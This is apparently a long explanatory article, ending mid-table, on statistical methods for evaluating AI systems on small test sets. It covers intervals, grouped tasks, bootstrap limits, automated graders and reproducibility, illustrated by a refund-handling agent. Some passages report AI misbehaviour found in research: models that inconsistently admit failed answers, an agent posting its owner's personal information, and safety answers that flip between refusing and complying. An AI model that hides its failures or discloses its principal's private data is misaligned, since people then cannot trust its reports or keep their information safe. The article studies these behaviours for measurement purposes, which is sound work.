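The two posteriors (the probability curves for each version's pass rate, given the data) also give the probability that the new version is better. Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of values from each curve and count how often the new version's value is higher. With 48 passes out of 60 for the new version and 42 for the old, the probability is about 89%. This calculation ignores the pairing of the two versions' results.

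For paired pass-or-fail results on fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends an interval devised by Bonett and Price. It needs only the number of tasks that went from fail to pass, *b*, and the number that went from pass to fail, *c*. It adds one imaginary task to each count, which keeps the interval from collapsing when a count is zero. The estimated improvement is *d* = (*b* − *c*)/(*n* + 2), and the interval is

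*d* ± 1.96 √( ( (*b* + *c* + 2)/(*n* + 2) − *d*² ) / (*n* + 2) ).

The conclusion depends on which combination of *b* and *c* lies behind the totals of 42 and 48:

| Fail to pass | Pass to fail | 95% interval for the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +1 to +18 points |
| 9 | 3 | −2 to +21 points |
| 18 | 12 | −8 to +27 points |

Only the result in the top row would let the firm say that the new version is better. In Arawjo's simulations, this interval did better than a paired Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues on false positives and worst-case coverage. The Bayesian method also got worse above about 125 items. This is probably a computing problem rather than a flaw in the theory, because the program draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and fewer of them land near the answer as data accumulate.

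### Allowing for groups of related tasks

None of these intervals allows for the firm's 15 groups. The four variants about missing parcels share a policy, a tool and probably a failure, so the fourth adds less information than the first. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) ).

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items within the same group, and *s̄* is the average score. If items in a group tend to pass or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows; otherwise, they cancel and the correction disappears.

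Miller adjusted the standard errors for clustering in results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

If every group has *m* items and any two items in a group have correlation ρ, the correction has a simple form. The test contains as much information as

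*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent items. With a correlation of 0.5, the refund firm's 60 tasks are worth 60 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 24. Putting 24 into the Wilson formula in place of 60 widens the interval to about 60% to 91%.

Is 0.5 a reasonable guess? Miller's figures imply correlations of very roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The MGSM figure is surprisingly low for what is literally the same problem in ten languages, and it suggests that rewording a refund request may change the outcome more often than the experts expect. The firm can see how much the guess matters:

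| Correlation within groups | Equivalent independent tasks | 95% interval for 48 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68% to 88% |
| 0.1 | 46 | 66% to 89% |
| 0.3 | 32 | 63% to 90% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 60% to 91% |
| 1 | 15 | 55% to 93% |

The groups affect the comparison between versions in the same way. In the favourable case, six tasks went from fail to pass and none went back. The paired standard error is 3.9 points if the groups are ignored. Miller's clustered formula gives 3.2 points if the six improvements came from six different situations, but 7.0 if four came from one situation and two from another. In the second case, the interval for the improvement runs from about −4 to +24. The firm would in effect have learned that its new version handles two situations better, which is a much weaker finding than improvement on six tasks.

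Fifteen groups is a small number for this formula. In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow on small data sets. A Bayesian model reached the right coverage at every size tested. It gives each group its own success rate and treats those rates as draws from a common distribution.

### Models that share information between items

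That Bayesian model is one of a family called mixed-effects models. In these models, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing) equals the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. The model estimates the abilities and treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve, whose spread it also estimates. It rates a question as hard if most systems fail it, so researchers can compare systems that attempted different questions.

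NIST tested this approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. Unlike the simple averages, they also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The language models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from another benchmark, but the variation in their results differed. On word problems about tables, their answers to any one question were consistent, and the variation was between questions. On logic puzzles, the same language model was more likely to pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next.

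The gain in precision comes from borrowing information across sets of answers to estimate how hard each question is. Twenty-two sets provide a good deal of that information. The refund firm has only two, from closely related versions, so it can borrow much less.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea. It presents a software package from AISI for hierarchical Bayesian models, which group trials within items, items within topics and topics within wider domains. As in optstop, the estimates draw on one another, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose the new version passed only 1 of the 4 tasks about damaged goods, a success rate of 25%. If the overall rate is 80% and the correlation within groups is 0.5, the pooled estimate for that group is 36%. If the correlation is 0.1, the estimate is 63%, because when groups differ little from one another, a bad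 result in one is more likely to be due to chance.

Luettgau and colleagues say that such models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. But in the example, the estimate for damaged goods depends heavily on how much the groups vary, which a small test measures poorly. The model also assumes that the groups are interchangeable draws from one population. If damaged goods follow a policy unlike all the others, pulling their estimate towards the average will hide a real weakness.

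A firm that fits one of these models should check it. The HiBayES workflow checks that the fitting procedure has converged and compares how well rival models predict the data. The firm can also simulate new results from the fitted model and see whether they resemble the real ones, for instance in how many groups pass all four tasks. With a test set this small, the most informative check is to refit the model with a different prior. If the interval moves by several points, the result depends heavily on the prior, and the firm should report both intervals.

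### The dispute over resampling and very small sets

Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead of a formula. A computer draws 60 results at random from the 60 observed, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores becomes the interval. The method is popular because it works for almost any measure. Miller notes that OpenAI's evaluation software uses it, but considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated.

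Arawjo goes further and advises strongly against using the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. The evidence comes from simulations behind evalstats, a free program released in September 2026 that picks a method to suit the data. The simulations covered pass-or-fail, continuous and rating-scale scores, drawn from both invented distributions and small random subsets of large real benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere. On paired pass-or-fail data, none of the variants reached the stated coverage even at 100 items. One variant, which adds a little random noise to each resampled score, had adequate coverage on continuous and rating-scale data, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the samples grew.

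Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level implies. This happens because resampling can't produce a kind of failure that the sample lacks. If a version passes all 60 tasks, every resample also contains 60 passes, and the bootstrap returns the same zero-width interval as the textbook formula. The bootstrap therefore seems clearly unsuitable for pass-or-fail scores on a test like the refund firm's.

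Whether to fit mixed models to very small test sets is less settled. Luettgau and colleagues present having little data as a reason to use these models, while Arawjo describes them as hard to fit to small samples, and evalstats reports no statistics below 15 items. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A Bayesian model with a sensible prior will nearly always return a plausible estimate, which is the stability that Luettgau and colleagues describe. Arawjo wants intervals that contain the truth as often as promised across many kinds of data, and a plausible estimate from 12 items doesn't guarantee that. For the refund firm, the Wilson interval with 24 equivalent tasks is easier to explain and audit. A hierarchical model would help mainly if the firm wanted an estimate for each of the 15 situations.

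### Making many comparisons

A 5% false positive rate applies to one comparison. Suppose the firm tests the old version and three candidates, all equally good. The chance that at least one of the six pairs shows a significant difference is about 20%. Arawjo gives the example of a developer choosing among 8 models and 5 prompts on 30 items. The 40 combinations form 780 pairs, so there would be about 39 false positives on average even if every combination were equally good.

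The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The Šidák correction is slightly less strict. For six comparisons, Šidák tests each one at 0.85%, which replaces 1.96 with 2.63 and makes every interval about a third wider. Both corrections are stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap, as they do when different pairs have versions in common and all versions attempt the same items.

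Shaffer's procedure recovers some of that loss by using the logical relations among the pairs. It tests the six pairs in order, starting with the smallest *p*-value, which it compares with 5%/6. If that pair really differs, at most three of the six pairs can still be equal, which happens when three versions match and the fourth differs. The procedure therefore compares each of the next three *p*-values with 5%/3. The Romano–Wolf procedure instead estimates from the data how strongly the comparisons are correlated and sets its thresholds accordingly. It did well in Arawjo's simulations, but Arawjo recommends it only with at least 30 items.

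Partial pooling in a hierarchical model pulls the extreme results that cause most false alarms toward the average. But it doesn't cap the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and how much protection it gives depends on the same assumptions about variation that are hard to check with a small test. Luettgau and colleagues hold that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once, but a firm that has promised its auditors a fixed error rate should still correct. A simpler solution is to name one main comparison before seeing any results, such as the new version against the old one on all 60 tasks, and to treat the rest as leads for further testing.

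### When a test has too few hard items

Better formulas can't help much when a system passes nearly everything. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has met this problem with the best-known measurement in the field. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task, measured by the time a human expert would take, a model can complete with 50% probability. METR gives each model six attempts at each task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A further formula from METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

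*h* (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve.

A test needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of 8-hour tasks and the test has nothing longer. The 50% horizon is about 12 hours if β is 2, 19 hours if β is 1, and 44 hours if β is 0.5. Without longer tasks that the model fails, we can't tell which curve is right.

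METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how a small test set can widen an interval. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and always failed only five. METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of tasks, then tasks, then attempts. Some resamples will contain hardly any of those five tasks, which makes the fitted horizon much longer. In Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

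Longer tasks reduce this uncertainty. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the number lasting 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, according to METR (2026). But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. By May the best models had caught up with the task set again, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

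METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evidence on public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new task set includes much longer tasks and that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete work that takes a person about a week, more than twice the 16 hours at which METR declared its previous set unreliable.

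An interval also leaves out uncertainty about its model's assumptions. METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times, the intervals widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single estimate.

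The shape of the curve also matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose roughly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Another reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which a mixed-effects model includes. It estimates that METR's horizons for 80% success are off by a factor of about ten.

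The refund firm will face a smaller version of this problem as its agent improves. If a later version passes 57 of the 60 tasks, the three failures may all be variants of one situation, and any comparison with the next version would then depend on a single kind of dispute. The firm can avoid this by asking its experts for harder situations now, while the new version still fails 12 tasks and they can see which kinds of request it handles wrongly.

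## Checking automated graders against a small set of human labels

All the intervals so far assume the pass and fail marks are correct. That is reasonable for the scores of 42 and 48 out of 60, because the firm's experts can read all 120 transcripts. They would struggle to read the 1,200 transcripts from ten trials per task, and they could not read the hundreds of thousands of requests relevant to wrong payments. An automated grader can read both sets. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Labelling with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human review and took about a fifteenth of the time.

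### How grader errors enter the score

A grader can pass bad work or fail good work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write *q*₁ for the share of good outputs that the grader passes and *q*₀ for the share of bad outputs that it fails. If the true success rate is θ, the grader's score will on average be

(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) θ + (1 − *q*₀).

The number of outputs does not appear in this formula, so grading more of them does not reduce the bias. Suppose the refund firm's grader passes 90% of correctly handled requests and fails 70% of mishandled ones. It will then measure true success rates of 70% and 80% as 72% and 78%, so a 10-point improvement will look like 6 points. In simulations with the same two error rates and 1,000 graded outputs, Lee and colleagues found that the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never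 contained the true rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of human labels to estimate an automated grader's error and correct for it. Evaluators draw *n* outputs at random for people to label, and the grader labels those as well as a much larger set of *N*. The evaluators estimate the grader's error by subtracting the human label from the grader's label for each of the *n* outputs and averaging the differences. They then subtract this estimate from the grader's average label on the larger set to get the corrected score.

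Both averages are uncertain, so their variances add. Writing *f* for the grader's label and *Y* for the human one, the 95% interval is

corrected score ± 1.96 √( Var(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N* ).

Suppose the new version handles 2,100 different simulated requests. The experts label 100 at random, and the grader passes 1,720 of the other 2,000, or 86%. On the 100, the labels compare as follows:

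| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 82 | 1 |
| Experts fail | 7 | 10 |

The grader passed 89 and the experts 83, so the grader's estimated error is +6 points and the corrected score is 80%. The differences between the grader's and experts' labels have a variance of 0.076, and the grader's labels on the large set have a variance of 0.120. The standard error is √(0.076/100 + 0.120/2,000), or 2.9 points, and the interval runs from about 74% to 86%. The experts' 100 labels alone would give 83%, with a wider interval of 76% to 90%. The interval around the grader's raw score, 84.5% to 87.5%, is the narrowest of the three and probably wrong.

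Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. Grading 200,000 transcripts instead of 2,000 would narrow the margin only from 5.6 points to 5.4.

If the grader is poor, this interval can be wider than the one from human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the grader's labels by a weight between 0 and 1, which falls towards 0 when the grader adds little information. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. Here the best weight is about 0.8, and combining the grader's labels with the 100 human labels gives about the same precision as 184 human labels alone.

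The method relies on the labelled outputs being a random sample of the same work. Suppose the firm saves money by reusing labels from the old version, which succeeds 70% of the time. With the error rates in the earlier example, the grader's score is 2 points too high for the old version and 2 points too low for the new one. The correction would then turn 78% into 76%, when the truth is 80%. Lee and colleagues instead recommend the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and solves their equation for θ:

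θ = (raw score + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

This gives 80%, because it assumes only that the grader makes each kind of mistake equally often on both versions. Assuming so little makes the estimate less precise. Applied to the table above, it gives about 78% with a margin of 10 points, wider than the margin from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots. None beat a direct estimate from the same number of human labels, although the strongest came close.

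Corrections also become unstable when people have labelled few outputs, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). To reduce this instability, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes restricting the grader's error rates to a range that is plausible given the data. This makes the estimate slightly biased but steadier, and it helps most when labels are scarce.

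### Why high agreement is not enough

Many researchers check a grader against a few human labels, report high agreement, and then run their tests on the raw grader scores. Arawjo simulated this practice while building evalstats. For scores on a rating scale, false positives were most common when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail scores, the rate fell as agreement rose, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

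The likely explanation is that a grader can rank outputs much as people do while slightly favouring one system. Random grading errors make this bias harder to detect. As those errors shrink, agreement with people rises, but the bias is also more likely to show up as a significant difference between the systems. Larger samples also make this more likely. Suppose the refund firm's two versions are equally good, but the new one writes warmer messages and the grader passes 88% of its transcripts against 84% for the old one. An ordinary test would find a significant difference about 21% of the time with 200 transcripts per version, and about 95% of the time with 2,000.

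Arawjo demonstrates the problem with a hypothetical researcher and 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored the topics almost equally (*p* = 0.47). The researcher averages the scores of six AI models and checks them against 30 human-scored essays per topic, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.66, or "substantial agreement". A test on the raw AI scores shows a difference between topics with *p* = 0.00019. The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. Prediction-powered correction raised *p* to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the exercise with 300 different random sets of human-scored essays, and the corrected test showed a difference in 5% of them, the expected false-positive rate.

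Grader bias can also hide a real improvement. In an example with artificial data, scores from a grader that favoured long answers showed no gain from a plainer writing style, but the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.4 points out of 25.

Arawjo therefore advises correcting the scores however good the agreement looks. The useful measure of grader quality is ρ², the squared correlation between grader and human labels, because it determines how much the grader adds:

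effective labels = *n* / (1 − ρ² (1 − *n*/total outputs)).

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about 1.5 labels, and advises against using a grader below 0.2. For pass-or-fail scores, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. Evalstats gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per system, and Arawjo suggests at least 30. Evaluators should choose the outputs to label at random and must not have used them to adjust the grader's instructions. If the grader agrees perfectly with the human labels in a small sample, the correction treats it as flawless, so Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled outputs, with one grader error in each direction.

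The refund firm's grader has a ρ² of about 0.48. On the 60-task test, labelling 30 transcripts by hand and leaving the other 30 to the grader would give about the same precision as 39 human labels, so the experts should read all 60. The grader helps only when there are far more transcripts than the experts can read.

### Rare failures

A grader that is nearly always right can still be almost useless for counting rare events. Suppose the new version pays the wrong person in 1 request in 10,000, exactly the firm's limit, and a grader checks 100,000 transcripts. It catches 90% of wrong payments and wrongly flags 0.1% of good transcripts. It will find 9 of the 10 wrong payments and raise about 100 false alarms, so the raw count is about 11 times the true number. A version that never paid the wrong person would produce about 100 flags, and one with twice the allowed error rate would produce about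 118. Chance alone moves such counts by about 10, so the firm could barely tell these versions apart.

When violations are rare, a grader with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong about many of the items it flags. Dobi and colleagues note that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a 0.1% false-alarm rate makes about half of the flags wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI tools that look for faulty citations, estimates that if 2% of references were faulty, about 24 of every 25 references GPT-5.1 flagged would be correct. Developers such as OpenAI face this problem when they use graders to search replayed conversations for rare misbehaviour.

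The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the right answer here only if the firm knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the firm believed the rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, its estimate of wrong payments would more than double, and at 0.11% the estimate would fall below zero. Measuring the rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 human labels.

Reading the 109 flagged transcripts is much easier, and it lets the experts rule out the false alarms and confirm nine wrong payments. To estimate how many the grader missed, the firm still has to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) had people reread 4,800 conversations that their system had labelled harmless. These readers found 4 toxic ones, or 0.083%, with an interval from 0.023% to 0.213%. Across about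 124,000 conversations, that range would mean about 30 to 260 missed cases.

Evaluators can misread such figures. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) checked a grader that looked for posts disclosing personal information about an agent's owner. People confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts and found 6 disclosures among 361 unflagged ones. The paper reports the second result as a false negative rate of 1.7%, but that is the share of unflagged posts that were disclosures. A false negative rate is the share of disclosures that the grader missed. In the refund example, the one missed payment is 0.001% of the unflagged transcripts but 10% of the wrong payments.

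If failures are this rare, a simple random sample of unflagged transcripts will usually contain none. Reading 3,000 and finding no failures would still be consistent with the grader having missed about 100 wrong payments in the batch. Pinterest samples risky content more heavily, then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The refund firm might read 1 in 10 of the unflagged transcripts in which a customer changed bank details, and 1 in 200 of the rest. Each wrong payment found in the first group would count as 10, and each one found in the second as 200. This works well if most misses are in the risky group, but a single wrong payment found in the other group would dominate the estimate.

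Using a second model to choose which labels to check may not help. Rahman and colleagues had two models label 898 conversations and flagged those on which they disagreed, but this caught about 5% of the first model's errors. Using the first model's own confidence scores caught 14%. A small program that used the model's ratings of features such as rising tension, and was trained on human-labelled examples, caught 69%.

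### Dividing the labelling budget

With money for 1,000 human labels, the firm could have one person label each of 1,000 transcripts or ten people label each of 100. In *Forest vs Tree*, a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice using five sets of human ratings on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. They compared a model that answers just as human raters do with a noisier one, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell them apart. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

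*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), Google's account of the work, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. It also concludes that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if evaluators choose the number of raters per item well. The best number depends on the measure. When the score was agreement with the majority vote, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five data sets. When the score compared the full spread of human opinion, the best number was between 40 and 240.

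Those large numbers call for caution. The best design for one set of toxic comments, 120 raters per item on a budget of 1,000 ratings, covers only about eight comments. The simulation draws items from one simple distribution, but eight real comments might miss an important kind of abuse. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings. Their simulation also ignored that one person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to each. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) allowed for this on the toxic comments in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, the budget needed for a majority-vote comparison rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

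Whether the refund firm's agent paid the right person is a matter of fact, so the firm's money is better spent on having one expert label each transcript and covering more transcripts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this. It found that rankings of systems were more stable when people rated twice as many documents once each. To learn whether customers find the agent's tone acceptable, the firm would need many people's opinions of each reply.

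The search for missed wrong payments also needs a second reader. An expert who misreads 1 good transcript in 1,000 will report about three wrong payments in a sample of 3,000 that contains none. Each would stand for about 33 in the full batch, so unless another expert checked all three, the firm would estimate about 100 missed wrong payments from reading errors alone.

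## Handling trials that cannot be repeated

The refund firm can rerun its 60 tasks overnight, but it can't easily retrain its agent or repeat a fraud exercise with staff who remember the first one. There are several ways to repeat a result, and each guards against a different kind of luck. A provider is the company that runs a model on its computers and answers requests to it. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it instructions and tools.

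| What evaluators repeat | What varies | Who can repeat it | What they lose if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling another answer | The model's random choice of words | Anyone with access to the model | They can't tell tasks the system always fails from tasks it sometimes fails |
| Rerunning the whole test | Memory, time limits, network faults | Anyone with the test software, though outsiders can't control the provider's machines | A machine fault looks like a weakness of the model |
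| Changing the provider or scaffold | The service that runs the model, or the tools around it | Anyone for openly released models; for others, often only the scaffold | The score may hold for one set-up only |
| Retraining the model | Starting values, order of the data, rounding | The developer, or outsiders if the model is small | They can't tell what the training method caused and what chance caused |
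| Repeating a study of people | The participants, their skills and the AI tools of the day | Anyone with the budget, but never with the same people in the same state | Luck and selection stay mixed with the effect |

### Sampling another answer and rerunning the test

Many safety tests sample only one answer per prompt, even though a second takes very little compute and a user who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), judging each prompt by one answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Answers flipped between refusing and complying at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

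Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how often agents get the same result twice. They ran each task five times and calculated an outcome consistency score. If *p̂* is the share of runs in which the agent passes a task, the score for that task is

(2*p̂* − 1)².

A task's consistency score equals 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. The overall score is the average over all tasks. Suppose one refund agent passes the same 48 of 60 tasks every time, and another has an 80% chance of passing each task. Both have a success rate of 80%, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.36. The difference matters because, as the researchers wrote in a comment to NIST published by Princeton University, developers can target a fixed set of failures but not failures that change from run to run. The refund firm could have a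 person handle the 12 cases that the first agent always fails.

A consistency score based on five runs is slightly too high for an inconsistent agent. An agent that passes each task half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance makes the runs look more consistent than the agent is.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and found low outcome consistency throughout. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it, so much of the variation came from sources such as rounding differences when providers process many users' requests together. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks, after dropping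 24 in which earlier reviewers had found errors.

Rerunning a whole test can also change the score because the machines may differ. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six settings for computing resources. The Claude model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest limit, which shut down any task that exceeded its allowance even briefly.

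Extra resources prevented some faults and also made the test easier. Raising resources to three times the specified amount cut faults unrelated to the model from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, faults fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4. Agents could now install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests, so they could solve tasks they previously couldn't.

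SWE-bench needs less memory, and giving it five times as much raised its scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably because the service slows when busy, though they did not measure this. The refund firm can easily protect its comparison by alternating the two versions task by task, so that a slow hour affects both.

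### Changing the provider or the scaffold

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, tested several openly released models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same, and every model's score varied by provider. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports from Epoch's charts that GLM-4.6 scored from about 80% to below 40% across 15 providers.

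Much of the 40-point spread comes from the service. Some providers rejected requests when they were busy, returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. One never received the setting that controls how much a model reasons, so its results were the same at all three levels. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, whereas for its own published scores it normally retries until no errors remain. The spread is therefore a fair picture of what a customer might receive from a careless provider, but a poor measure of the model. Providers also served new models worse than established ones, so scores were least reliable at release, when buyers most want them.

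An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. The interface through which the scaffold calls the model can also matter. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Wording mattered much less on GPQA-Diamond, a simple question-and-answer test with only 198 questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% with various prompts and temperatures, and Epoch saw about the same spread when it repeated the test without changing anything.

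Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. The refund firm's choice is simpler. It wants to estimate the success of the whole system its customers will meet, so it should test with the scaffold and provider it will use. If it later moves to a cheaper provider, its old score will no longer apply and it should rerun the 60 tasks.

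### Retraining the model

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, repeated one training procedure 20 times on a small language model. The procedure rewarded the model for solving arithmetic puzzles, and the reward did not depend on what the model wrote when it failed. Success rates stayed between 34% and 49% across the runs, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

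Tiny differences were enough to cause this. In one experiment, the researchers fixed the random seed and the data and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples. The division would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Across six such divisions, the model's admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%. When the researchers repeated a run with an identical set-up, all five attempts gave the same result to the last digit.

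The likely reason is that the reward left this behaviour free to drift. The researchers tested the idea with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." Its frequency varied from 0 to 90% between runs when nothing in the prompt determined its use. When a marker in the prompt did, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model on failed answers made admissions more consistent, though at this size it also reduced accuracy somewhat.

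Other repeated runs also suggest that abilities reproduce fairly well, while behaviour that training doesn't directly reward can vary more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for its main experiments because of the cost. In a check with three seeds, the baseline model's average score stayed between 54.0 and 54.5. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained models of five small sizes with nine new seeds each and found that training was highly consistent, with a few outliers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five copies of a model, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds, whose harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case.

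These models are far smaller than the ones firms deploy, and the pattern is less clear at larger sizes. In eight training runs of a model about 20 times larger, Feng and colleagues found that the admission rate ranged from 6% to 63%, but the success rate also varied widely, from 30% to 62%.

The refund firm doesn't need the same check, because it will release one particular trained model and can test that model directly. Variation between training runs matters when the firm wants to reuse evidence from an old version. Even if the old version always told customers when a payment had failed, a version retrained by the same method could complete just as many tasks and stop doing so. The firm should therefore test every new version for behaviour that the training didn't reward, however good the old version's record.

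### METR's developer trials

Studies of people are the hardest to repeat, and METR's attempt to repeat one shows why. METR wanted to know how much AI speeds up experienced programmers, because faster programming could speed up AI research. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

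METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had not noticed the slowdown, and they overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average. The paired design was efficient because every developer worked under both conditions.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and more people. The 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to save time. The estimated change in task time was −18% for returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR judged the data an unreliable guide to the true effect because of how developers had behaved.

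| What happened in the second trial | How it affects the result | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| More developers declined to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI | The trial loses people who expect the most from AI | Understates the speed-up |
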